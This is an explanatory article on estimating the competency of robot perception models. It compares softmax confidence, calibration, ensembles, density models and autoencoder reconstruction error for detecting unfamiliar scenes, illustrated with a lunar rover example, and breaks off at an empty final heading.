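# Competency estimation for safe robot navigation: probabilistic and reconstruction-based methods compared

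## What does it mean for a robot's perception to be competent?

A robot's perception model is the neural network that turns a camera image into a label, a position estimate or a map for steering. Its competency on an image is the probability that its output for that image is correct, and competency estimation is the task of estimating this probability while the robot is operating. Ground robots and aircraft increasingly rely on such networks, which can fail without any outward sign on scenes unlike their training data. A robot with a usable estimate of competency can respond to a low value by slowing down, choosing another route, stopping or handing control to a person. Some researchers derive the estimate from probabilistic models of the network's predictions or of its training data. Others measure how badly a second network reconstructs the image, and a few combine the two approaches.

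### A rover meets an astronaut

In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) worked with a rover in a simulated lunar landscape. Its perception model is an image classifier trained to distinguish bumpy ground, smooth ground, the inside of a crater and the edge of a crater. The training images showed an uninhabited moon, without the astronauts, habitat and ladders that the rover encountered in the test drives.

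The classifier assigns a terrain label to the camera image. A path planner then samples 128 candidate sequences of speed and steering commands, predicts where each would take the rover over the next six seconds, discards paths that leave the camera's view and picks the one with the lowest cost. A controller (a linear-quadratic regulator, which balances deviation from the path against control effort) steers the rover along it. Pohland and Tomlin's published cost function includes only heading and distance to the goal, so a path through an astronaut is penalized no more than a path beside one unless some part of the perception system marks that area of the scene as suspect. Without such marking, the rover hit something in 70% of its trials.

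The classifier's own confidence is the obvious candidate for a competency score. The network's last layer produces one raw number, a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to one. Each class's share is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the logits. If the logits for smooth ground, bumpy ground, crater interior and crater edge are 4, 1, 0 and −1, smooth ground gets a share of about 0.93 and the other three together get about 0.07. The classifier predicts the class with the largest share, and engineers often read that share as the probability that the prediction is right.

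The list of classes is closed, though. An astronaut has no logit, so the formula distributes the whole probability among kinds of ground.

### Where errors come from

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, introduced competence as a generalised form of predictive uncertainty and traced that uncertainty to three sources. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the images or overlap between classes. They give the example of a classifier for red and blue, whose predictions for purple will always be uncertain. On the moon, a picture taken right at a crater's rim is similarly ambiguous. Model uncertainty comes from a poor fit between the network and the true relation of images to labels, and it generally shrinks as the training data grow. Distributional uncertainty arises when a robot encounters images from a different distribution than the training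 images. Such images are called out-of-distribution (OOD), while images from the training distribution are in-distribution.

The astronaut is a case of distributional uncertainty, which a high softmax value does not rule out. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, call data uncertainty a "known-unknown", because the model can recognise a hard case of a familiar kind, and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown". One reason softmax can miss distributional uncertainty is that it depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting ten from each of the four logits above still gives smooth ground 0.93, although every class now has far weaker support. In Malinin and Gales's analysis, the total of the exponentiated logits could indicate how confident to be in a prediction, but the standard training objective constrains only the proportions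 between classes.

The other part is which features the network learns. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. They distinguish uncertainty about which known label fits from uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the known distribution at all. Either can be high when the other is low. Photographs of several objects produce high label uncertainty even though they come from the training distribution, while some OOD textures produce none. More training data of the same kind does not help. With unlimited pictures of the empty moon, model uncertainty would nearly vanish, but the astronaut would be just as unfamiliar. Measurements on the rover's kind of data agree with this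 account. In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) found that the largest softmax share tended to be at or near one whether the image was correctly classified, misclassified or OOD.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The term usually covers both new content, such as an object of an unseen class, and familiar content whose appearance has changed, such as a daytime scene at night. It is hard to say how much appearance must change before an image counts as OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as the brightness factor rose from one to four, but the decline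 does not show where in-distribution ends. They argue that, strictly, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution. In practice, researchers count held-out images from the same collection as in-distribution and choose the OOD set by hand, so a published detection rate always depends partly on that choice.

### The definition and its lower bound

Write f̂ for the perception model and f for the true labelling. Pohland and Tomlin define the competency on an image X as

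ρ(X) = P( f̂(X) = f(X) | X ).

The predicted label for any one image is either right or wrong, but the true label isn't available while the robot is driving, so competency is expressed as the probability that the prediction is correct. Rajendran and LeVine defined it more broadly, as the probability that the error, measured however the user chooses, stays below a tolerance δ. The two definitions are equivalent when the error only records whether the label is right or wrong. The broader definition also covers perception models that output a position, where the tolerance might be half a metre. A competency score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates this probability for a whole image.

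Estimating it directly would require knowing how the model behaves on images unlike any in the training data. The way around this is to split the probability. Let D be the event that X is in-distribution. Either D holds or it does not, so

P(correct | X) = P(correct | X, D) × P(D | X) + P(correct | X, not D) × P(not D | X).

The second product covers correct answers on unfamiliar images. Rajendran and LeVine regarded it as intractable for anyone who has only in-distribution training data, and set it to zero. Since a product of probabilities cannot be negative, leaving it out can only lower the total:

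P(correct | X) ≥ P(correct | X, D) × P(D | X).

Suppose the classifier gives "smooth ground" a softmax value of 0.95, and a separate check estimates a 0.20 probability that the image is in-distribution. The bound is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. With softmax alone, the rover would have driven on, but this bound is far below 0.8, the threshold Pohland and Tomlin used for when the system should stop trusting its perception.

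Omitting the term lowers the competency estimate by an amount that depends on the image. In the example, the missing term could be anything from 0 to 0.80, so the true competency lies between 0.19 and 0.99. If the classifier were right on half of such unfamiliar images, it would be 0.59. When the in-distribution probability is 0.98, the missing term is at most 0.02 and the bound is nearly exact. A high score is therefore informative, but a low one may mean either that the model is wrong or only that the image is too unfamiliar to tell. If the image shows a class the model has never learned, the omission causes no error, because every label the model can give is wrong. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, tested such a case, using 20 km/h signs and a classifier that had learned German speed limit signs only from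 30 km/h upwards. The estimate can be too low for scenes with odd lighting or a little dust on the lens, which the model may well handle. Rajendran and LeVine accept this because they consider trusting a faulty model worse than distrusting a sound one.

The inequality holds for the true probabilities, but a robot has only estimates. If the check had put the in-distribution probability at 0.90 when it was actually 0.20, the product would be 0.86 and could not be relied on as a bound. The softmax value is also only an estimate of P(correct | X, D), and a network can be overconfident even on familiar images. Most of the work in this field therefore goes into estimating the two factors well. PaRCE, for instance, estimates the in-distribution factor from the error of a network that compresses and rebuilds the image.

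### Measuring whether a score works

To compare scores, researchers run them on images whose true status they know and measure how well low values identify the bad cases. In Pohland and Tomlin's evaluations, a "positive" is a misclassified or OOD image, which should have a low score. The table lists ten invented scores in ascending order, four from such faulty images and six from sound ones. The last three columns give the share of each group at or below that score and the gap between the two shares.

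| Score | Image | Faulty so far | Sound so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | faulty | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | sound | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | faulty | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | faulty | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | sound | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.88 | sound | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | faulty | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.94 | sound | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.97 | sound | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
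| 0.99 | sound | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A system that flags every image scoring 0.60 or less as unreliable catches three of the four faulty images. It produces one false alarm, the sound image at 0.25, and one miss, the faulty image at 0.90.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty image scores lower than a randomly chosen sound one. The table has 24 such pairs, and the faulty image scores lower in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of faulty images and the share of sound images that score below it. Here it is 0.58.

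The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of sound images the system must distrust to catch at least 95% of the faulty ones. With only four faulty images, it has to catch all four, which requires raising the threshold to 0.90. Three of the six sound images fall at or below that threshold, so the rate is 0.50.

These measures can disagree sharply. If the faulty image at 0.90 scored 0.995 instead, the model would be more confident in that mistake than in any correct answer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would stay at 0.58 and the AUROC would fall only to 0.67, but the false positive rate would rise to 1.00, because any threshold that catches that image also rejects every sound one. Softmax behaves like this on the lunar images. Pohland and Tomlin report an AUROC of 0.76 for telling correctly classified images from OOD ones, which seems serviceable, but a false positive rate of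 1.00. The false positive rate matters more for a vehicle that must catch nearly every failure.

Some papers use the same name for the reverse quantity. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-distribution images, then measure the fraction of OOD images it also accepts. If all four faulty images in the table were OOD, that rate would be 0.75, compared with 0.50 under the earlier definition. Across the 14 image classifiers they tested, the OOD acceptance rate for softmax-type scores averaged more than 60%.

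### Unfamiliar, wrong, unsafe

Grouping misclassified and OOD images together as "positives" hides the difference between error and unfamiliarity. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, which only partly overlaps with the set of in-distribution inputs. Some brightened CIFAR-10 pictures are unfamiliar but still get the right label, and a monitor that rejects them makes the system less available without making it safer. Other pictures are ordinary test images that get the wrong label. A monitor that detects only unfamiliarity accepts them, which is the more dangerous failure. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade monitors on whether they catch errors, and should treat unfamiliarity as a proxy for error.

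Competency is defined as the probability of being correct, so it measures how likely an error is. The lower bound on that probability also accounts for unfamiliarity, because it treats every answer on an unfamiliar image as wrong.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitors for unfamiliar input from monitors for model error, and adds a check on whether the vehicle is within the operating conditions its designers specified. The paper applies this scheme to finding the runway in camera images during a landing. An aircraft can meet every specified condition of weather and position while its camera still produces an image unlike the training set. Leaving the specified conditions may degrade performance without creating a hazard.

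Whether the resulting action is unsafe depends on more than the perception model. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose detector misses an unfamiliar bird far away, which is much less likely to end in a collision than missing a tree close by. A fast drone may also have no time to recover from a single missed detection. The fallback, a behaviour meant to be safe that replaces normal operation once the system detects that its perception may be unreliable, can do harm if it lands the drone on a busy road. An action can also be unsafe when the label is correct. "Smooth ground" may be a fair description of most of the rover's image while an astronaut stands in the middle of it.

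## How do probabilistic models estimate whether perception can be trusted?

The lower bound on competency is the probability that a prediction is correct, given an in-distribution image, multiplied by the probability that the image is in-distribution. Most probabilistic methods estimate one of these two factors. For the first, temperature scaling corrects the prediction's confidence, while dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks measure how much the prediction varies between networks. For the second, Gaussian class models and normalizing flows model the training images and measure how well a new image fits. Evidential networks can use both approaches.

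### Correcting the softmax value

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that large networks tend to be overconfident. They attribute this to the training loss, which a network can still reduce by becoming more confident after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. They measured the problem with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of images in each.

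Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same number T before applying the softmax function:

share of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

For the lunar logits 4, 1, 0 and −1, a temperature of T = 2 lowers the share of smooth ground from 0.93 to 0.69. Engineers choose T after training, by minimising the average of −log(share of the true class) on held-out labelled images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, this method cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images.

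Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number T, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted label never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear rescaling with this property. They also point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out images, as can easily happen with a small set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and the fitted classifier becomes completely confident. One remedy they give is to forbid temperatures below one.

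None of this helps with the astronaut. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test images share one distribution, and a temperature fitted to pictures of the empty moon may be wrong for other images. (Conformal prediction, which uses held-out images to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, makes a similar assumption in its basic form.) *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. With only two classes, changing the temperature also leaves the AUROC the same, because the larger share always rises with the gap between the two logits and so the images keep the same confidence ranking.

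### Comparing several networks

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training images about equally well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over these settings, written θ, and averages their predictions:

P(y | X, data) = ∫ P(y | X, θ) P(θ | data) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods average the predictions of a few sampled networks. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and samples from it. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately. In the bootstrap version, each network learns from its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement.

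Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, which discourages the network from memorising its data. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network several times, and treats the differing outputs as the predictions of different networks.

How much the predictions differ is informative in itself. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels, and it splits as follows:

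entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information.

If four networks each give the labels "smooth ground" and "crater edge" a probability of 0.5, the average prediction and every individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, which leaves a mutual information of zero. All four networks give the same ambiguous prediction, so this is data uncertainty. If two networks instead give smooth ground a probability of 1 and the other two give crater edge a probability of 1, the average prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has none. The mutual information is then 1 bit, and all of the uncertainty is model uncertainty. A single softmax output of 0.5 for each label could not distinguish the two cases.

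### Counting evidence

Evidential networks also aim to distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, but in a single pass. They output a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, with one positive parameter β for each class. The expected probability of a class is its β divided by the sum of all the β values, and that sum measures how much evidence supports the prediction. For example, β values of (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give each of two classes an expected probability of 0.5, but (50, 50) indicates strong evidence that the case is ambiguous, while (1, 1) indicates ignorance.

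The network has to learn when the total should be small. Malinin and Gales's prior networks learn this from OOD training examples, which a robot's designers may not have. Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, an off-road navigation system, adopted a design that takes the evidence from how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of the input:

β = β_prior + n p, with n = N × density(z).

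Here p is the network's ordinary vector of probabilities, z is the feature vector it computes from the input, and N is a fixed budget. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, the prior gives each a β of 1, and p is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If n is 96, the expected probability of the most likely outcome is (1 + 67.2)/100, or 0.68. If n is 1, it is (1 + 0.7)/5, or 0.34, not far above the 0.25 given by the prior alone. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of the density.

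### Measuring the fit with the training images

The simplest such models work on the features in the network's last hidden layer, just before the logits. For each class, one computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features of its training images, which together define a Gaussian distribution. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image from the class is

d = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

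The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the centre of a class, in units of the class's own spread. For example, suppose the smooth-ground images have two uncorrelated features, centred on (5, 2), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Image A has the features (8, 2) and image B has (5, 5), so both are 3 units from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance of A is √((3/2)² + (0/0.5)²) = 1.5, which is typical of the class. For B it is √((0/2)² + (3/0.5)²) = 6, which is far outside the class's range. The usual out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the distance to the nearest class.

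A Gaussian assumes that the features of each class form an elliptical cloud. A normalizing flow can learn more complicated shapes. It consists of a chain of invertible functions, together called g, which transform the features into a standard normal distribution with density p₀. The density of the original features is then

p(z) = p₀(g(z)) × |det(∂g/∂z)|,

where the determinant corrects for the stretching or squeezing that g does. In one dimension, let g(z) = (z − 10)/2. A feature of 12 maps to 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Since g halves all lengths, the density at 12 is half of that, 0.121.

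### The ALICE score

Rajendran and LeVine combined estimates of the two factors in a score they call ALICE (Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation):

ALICE(X) = max_j [1 − F_j(d_j)] × Σ_j 1[E(f̂(X), c_j) < δ] p̂(c_j | X, D).

F_j(d_j) is the share of training images whose Mahalanobis distance from class j is at most d_j, the distance of the new image, so 1 − F_j(d_j) is the share that lie farther away. The largest such share across all classes estimates the probability that the new image is in-distribution. If 83% of the training images are farther from the smooth-ground centre than A, 2% are farther than B, and no other class gives a larger share, the estimates are 0.83 for A and 0.02 for B.

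The sum estimates the probability of a correct answer on an in-distribution image. Its probabilities p̂ come from a transfer classifier, a logistic regression trained on the same features. Rajendran and LeVine chose logistic regression because it tends to be well calibrated. The indicator 1[...] is one when the perception model's error E would be below the tolerance δ if c_j were the true label, and zero otherwise. If E is defined only as right or wrong, the only nonzero term is the transfer classifier's probability for the label that the perception model predicted. If that probability is 0.95 for both images, A scores 0.83 × 0.95 = 0.79 and B scores 0.02. Other error measures include different terms in the sum. For example, with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true label's softmax share, a tolerance of 0.2 includes only labels with a share above 0.82.

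The transfer classifier is separate from the perception model's output layer, so the score falls when the two disagree. This matters most for badly trained networks. Rajendran and LeVine tested a small network that recognised only 12% of handwritten digits after one training iteration. They measured average precision, which equals 1 if every competent prediction ranks above every incompetent one, and averaged it over 100 tolerances. ALICE scored 0.999 and softmax 0.05. For a fully trained network on CIFAR-100, ALICE scored 0.978 and softmax 0.975, so ALICE should offer little gain for a well-trained classifier on familiar images.

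ALICE's gain over softmax was larger on unfamiliar images. On an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of house numbers, ALICE had an average precision of 0.970, compared with 0.816 for softmax. Without the in-distribution factor, ALICE fell to 0.500, no better than a random ranking. But house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and a rock of an unfamiliar colour would be a harder test.

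One weakness is the way ALICE turns a distance into a probability. The 0.83 for image A is its rank among the training images, which does not tell how often images at that distance turn out to be OOD. Pohland and Tomlin kept the product and replaced this step in their work on image regions. They modelled the training features as a Gaussian mixture, computed the Mahalanobis distance to each class, and fed the distances into a logistic regression:

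p̂(D | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_j w_j d_j))).

With a single class, b = 6 and w = −2, image A would get a probability of 0.95 and image B 0.002. Another logistic regression supplies the class probability, as in ALICE. The drawback is that a logistic regression learns from examples of both outcomes, so its probabilities depend on which images are used as unfamiliar examples during fitting.

### From the estimate to the route

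An early attempt to use such estimates for steering came from Toubeh and Tokekar (2019), in *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception*. A drone photographs the ground ahead of a wheeled robot, and a segmentation network assigns each pixel one of 12 labels. Each label has a fixed cost, such as 1 for road, 5 for vegetation and 140 for a person. The planner, a standard shortest-path search, then minimises the total of

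C(p) = L(p) + λ V(p)

over the pixels p of a route. L is the cost of the predicted label. V is the standard deviation of the label costs across several dropout passes or several bootstrap networks, averaged over the labels, and λ sets the weight of uncertainty. With λ at 8, a "road" pixel with an uncertainty of 6 costs 1 + 48 = 49. A "vegetation" pixel with an uncertainty of 0.5 costs 9, so the planner prefers to cross the grass.

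Toubeh and Tokekar judged the routes by a "surprise factor", the difference between a route's expected cost and its cost under the true labels, divided by the latter. On 20 aerial images with ten start and goal pairs each, it averaged 0.59 without uncertainty, 0.48 with dropout and 0.43 with the bootstrap ensemble. The true cost fell from 7,925 without uncertainty to 6,911 with dropout and 7,303 with the ensemble, both still more than twice the 3,200 achieved by a planner with perfect labels. The ensemble thus predicted the costs of its routes better, but dropout found lower-cost routes. Dropout ran up to five passes in parallel on the graphics processor with little extra time, whereas the ensemble took orders of magnitude longer because the computer had to load each network from memory.

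EVORA uses the evidential design to avoid repeated passes. For each patch of terrain, it predicts traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. It takes the patch's elevation and its terrain labels from a segmentation network, and outputs a probability for each of a range of traction values. It predicts a range because one bush may let a robot through while another that looks the same stops it. The planner accounts for this data uncertainty by simulating routes with the average traction over the worst part of the distribution.

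Unfamiliar terrain gets separate treatment. A normalizing flow estimates the density of the patch's features, and Cai and colleagues rescale it to a confidence score,

g = (p(z) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities among the training patches. A negative score means that the patch fits the training data less well than every patch in it. The planner adds a penalty to routes through patches below a chosen threshold.

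Cai and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation built from recordings of two forests, one for training and one for testing. Raising the threshold improved the rate of reaching the goal by up to 30% but made routes slower. They then trained Spot, a four-legged robot, on five minutes of walking data and tested it in much taller vegetation than it had encountered in training. With the threshold at zero, Spot completed six runs without human help. Without the density test, it tended to get stuck and people had to steer it free. Six runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the improvement is consistent with the simulation.

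The density test can miss unfamiliar objects because the flow receives a patch only after the segmentation network has labelled it. If the network labels an unfamiliar object as grass and the object is at an ordinary height, it can pass as familiar terrain. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fail where lighting or season changes how a scene looks, and that uncertainty in segmentation needs to be addressed separately.

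*Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025), a University of Washington doctoral thesis from the US defence research programme RACER, extends the question to terrain the sensors cannot see because it is hidden or out of range. It presents one local planner that accounts for uncertainty and another that uses sparse long-range measurements to avoid distant obstacles earlier. The thesis also reduces uncertainty by using ordinary video footage to adapt perception and planning to a new environment. The adapted system performed comparably to one that relied on expensive robot data. For the rover, this would mean adapting the perception model with footage of an inhabited moon before the drive.

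### Confident agreement on unfamiliar images

Dropout and ensembles detect an unfamiliar image only if the sampled networks disagree about it. If every network gives an image of an astronaut a 0.99 probability of being smooth ground, the mutual information is zero and the average confidence is 0.99. This is quite possible because all the networks learned to distinguish the same four kinds of ground from images of the same empty lunar surface.

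Li and colleagues argue that the problem is one of principle, because unlimited in-distribution data would eliminate model uncertainty but not OOD images. They demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation to make its last layer Bayesian. As they added training data, the classifier got worse at detecting OOD images, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network. The experiment tested the Bayesian reasoning behind dropout and ensembles but did not include either method.

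Feature distances can fail for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats because training had not required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

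One response is to train the network to be uncertain on outlier images. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance. Another is to add an "anything else" class. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers correctly assigned bottles and cans to it, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to its known class of porcupines. Larger networks with broader training also help, though slowly. Even with the largest model they examined, trained on internet-scale data, a detector that had learned from both in-distribution and OOD features fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC. They estimated that no method based on those features could close that gap.

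A more practical defence is that robots rarely have anything close to unlimited data. Five minutes of walking data leaves a good deal of model uncertainty to measure. Dropout can also catch plain errors. In aerial pictures from a farm that was not in the training set, Toubeh and Tokekar's network consistently labelled a car as background, but its uncertainty there was visibly higher. It seems reasonable to treat disagreement between networks as a warning, but not to treat agreement as enough reason to proceed.

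### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A density model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind it was trained on, even though describing the training images directly should in theory make it more reliable. In a well-known example from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained normalizing flows and two other kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10 and found that photographs of house numbers received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 pictures. The same reversal appeared for several other pairs of image collections. It persisted in flows whose functions change all volumes by a constant factor, so the determinant in the density formula cannot fully explain it.

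Density models have trouble detecting OOD images partly because they estimate only one of the two densities needed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is OOD depend on its density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution, and a model of the training images supplies only the second. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data, where in-distribution values follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the training data assigns −1.5 and 1.5 the same density, although 1.5 is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more likely to be OOD and reaches 0.92.

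The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detection improved steadily as they deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrices towards the identity matrix. In the earlier example, this means that the plain distance, under which images A and B are equally unusual, worked better than the Mahalanobis distance. A developer therefore cannot choose a density model for OOD detection by how well it fits the training data.

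An image can also have high density without being typical. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 32 units from it. An image near the centre would have a higher likelihood than any training image and still be highly unusual. Typicality tests therefore flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Other proposals divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model, or correct it for how simple the image is. Li and colleagues object that typicality can be defined in several ways, which can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

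EVORA estimates the density of the features its network learned for predicting traction, instead of the density of raw images. On synthetic terrain with unfamiliar slopes and heights, training the flow that estimates this density together with the traction predictor gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for training them one after the other. Shaping the features for the density estimate evidently helps, but the ImageNet result shows that using features instead of raw images is not enough by itself. A density threshold needs testing on unfamiliar terrain that the robot is likely to meet.

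## What does reconstruction error reveal about an unfamiliar scene?

Reconstruction methods test whether an image is in-distribution without estimating its density. Engineers train an autoencoder on the same images as the perception model. This network compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The difference between a new image and its rebuilt version is the reconstruction loss, which should be low for familiar scenes and high for unfamiliar ones. The method needs neither labels nor examples of unfamiliar images, which suits a robot whose designers cannot predict what it will encounter. However, the autoencoder rebuilds some unfamiliar images very well, and much of the later research addresses this problem.

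### Compressing and rebuilding an image

The encoder f turns an image x into a code, and the decoder g turns the code back into an image. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning systems, uses the standard formula for the loss:

loss(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the original image and those of its reconstruction. Dividing it by the number of pixels gives the mean squared error. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average error on the training images. If the encoder's code were as large as the image, the network could copy every pixel and rebuild any image. Designers therefore add a bottleneck by making the code much smaller than the image. The network then has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as a black sky above grey ground, so it should rebuild images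 without those regularities badly.

As a simplified example, a lunar camera might have only four pixels, two for the sky and two for the ground, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the training images, the sky is always black and the two ground pixels are usually almost equal. An autoencoder whose code is a single number can reconstruct these images well by storing the average brightness of the ground. It then rebuilds the sky as black and gives both ground pixels the stored brightness.

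| Scene | Original pixels | Code | Rebuilt pixels | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ground | 0, 0, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0, 0, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.001 |
| Astronaut on the right | 0, 0.90, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0, 0, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.223 |
| Boulder field | 0, 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.080 |
| White panel on the ground | 0, 0, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0, 0, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.000 |

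The smooth ground gets a low loss and the astronaut gets a high one, as they should. The boulder field is a rare but familiar scene, and the network reconstructs it badly because one number cannot store the contrast between sunlit and shaded rock. The white panel is brighter than any ground in the training images, yet the network reconstructs it perfectly.

### From a loss to a decision

*OOD-RL-Bench* warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability. A loss of 0.08 means little without the losses on familiar images for comparison. The threshold for novelty is usually a high percentile of the training losses. At the 99th percentile, ten of 1,000 training images lie above it. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, describe an older rule that based the threshold on the largest training loss. Under that rule, a single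 odd training image could raise the threshold for every later image.

If the threshold in the lunar example is 0.01, the detector catches the astronaut, raises a false alarm for the boulder field and misses the panel. If boulder fields made up 5% of the training images, the 99th percentile would rise to about 0.08. That would remove most of the false alarms on boulders, but an unfamiliar object with a loss of 0.04 would also go undetected.

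In principle, a threshold at the 99th percentile gives false alarms on 1% of new images of familiar scenes, which is six a minute on average for a camera that takes ten pictures a second. The real rate can be higher because the network has partly memorised its training images. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) measured this effect in a system that finds defects in factory products. The 99.9th percentile of the anomaly score over an image's pixels averaged 8.4 on defect-free images used in training, but 22.3 on defect-free images held out from training. Setting the threshold on held-out images is therefore safer.

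### A fast car in familiar hallways

Richter and Roy (2017) brought the method to robot navigation in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. Most planners restricted a robot to the part of the map it had already observed, which kept it safe but slow. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, replaced this restriction with a learned estimate of the probability that an action would end in a collision. A first version drove up to twice as fast as conventional planners without collisions, and did not use raw camera images. Another version used a neural network to process camera images, because they contain useful information well beyond the range at which a robot can accurately measure the shape of its surroundings.

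Richter and Roy worried that a collision-prediction network could make erratic predictions in unfamiliar places, and that ensembles and dropout might not give accurate uncertainty estimates there. They therefore trained an autoencoder on the same images as the network. If the mean squared error of its reconstruction of a new image exceeded the 99th percentile of the training losses, the robot stopped using the network and reverted to a safe prior behaviour. It drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy in familiar types of environment. In unfamiliar ones, it drove cautiously while collecting and labelling new training images. The system could thus start with no training and gradually learn to drive quickly in more places.

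A false alarm only slows this robot down, because its fallback is to keep driving more cautiously. If the check misses an unfamiliar scene, the robot keeps driving fast while relying on a network that has never encountered such a scene. Researchers have since used reconstruction error to trigger a fallback in aircraft taxiing as well. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, by Jing and Boularias, applies a similar check to plans, using an autoencoder to reject actions that would take a predictive model of the world outside its training data.

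### Unfamiliar images that rebuild well

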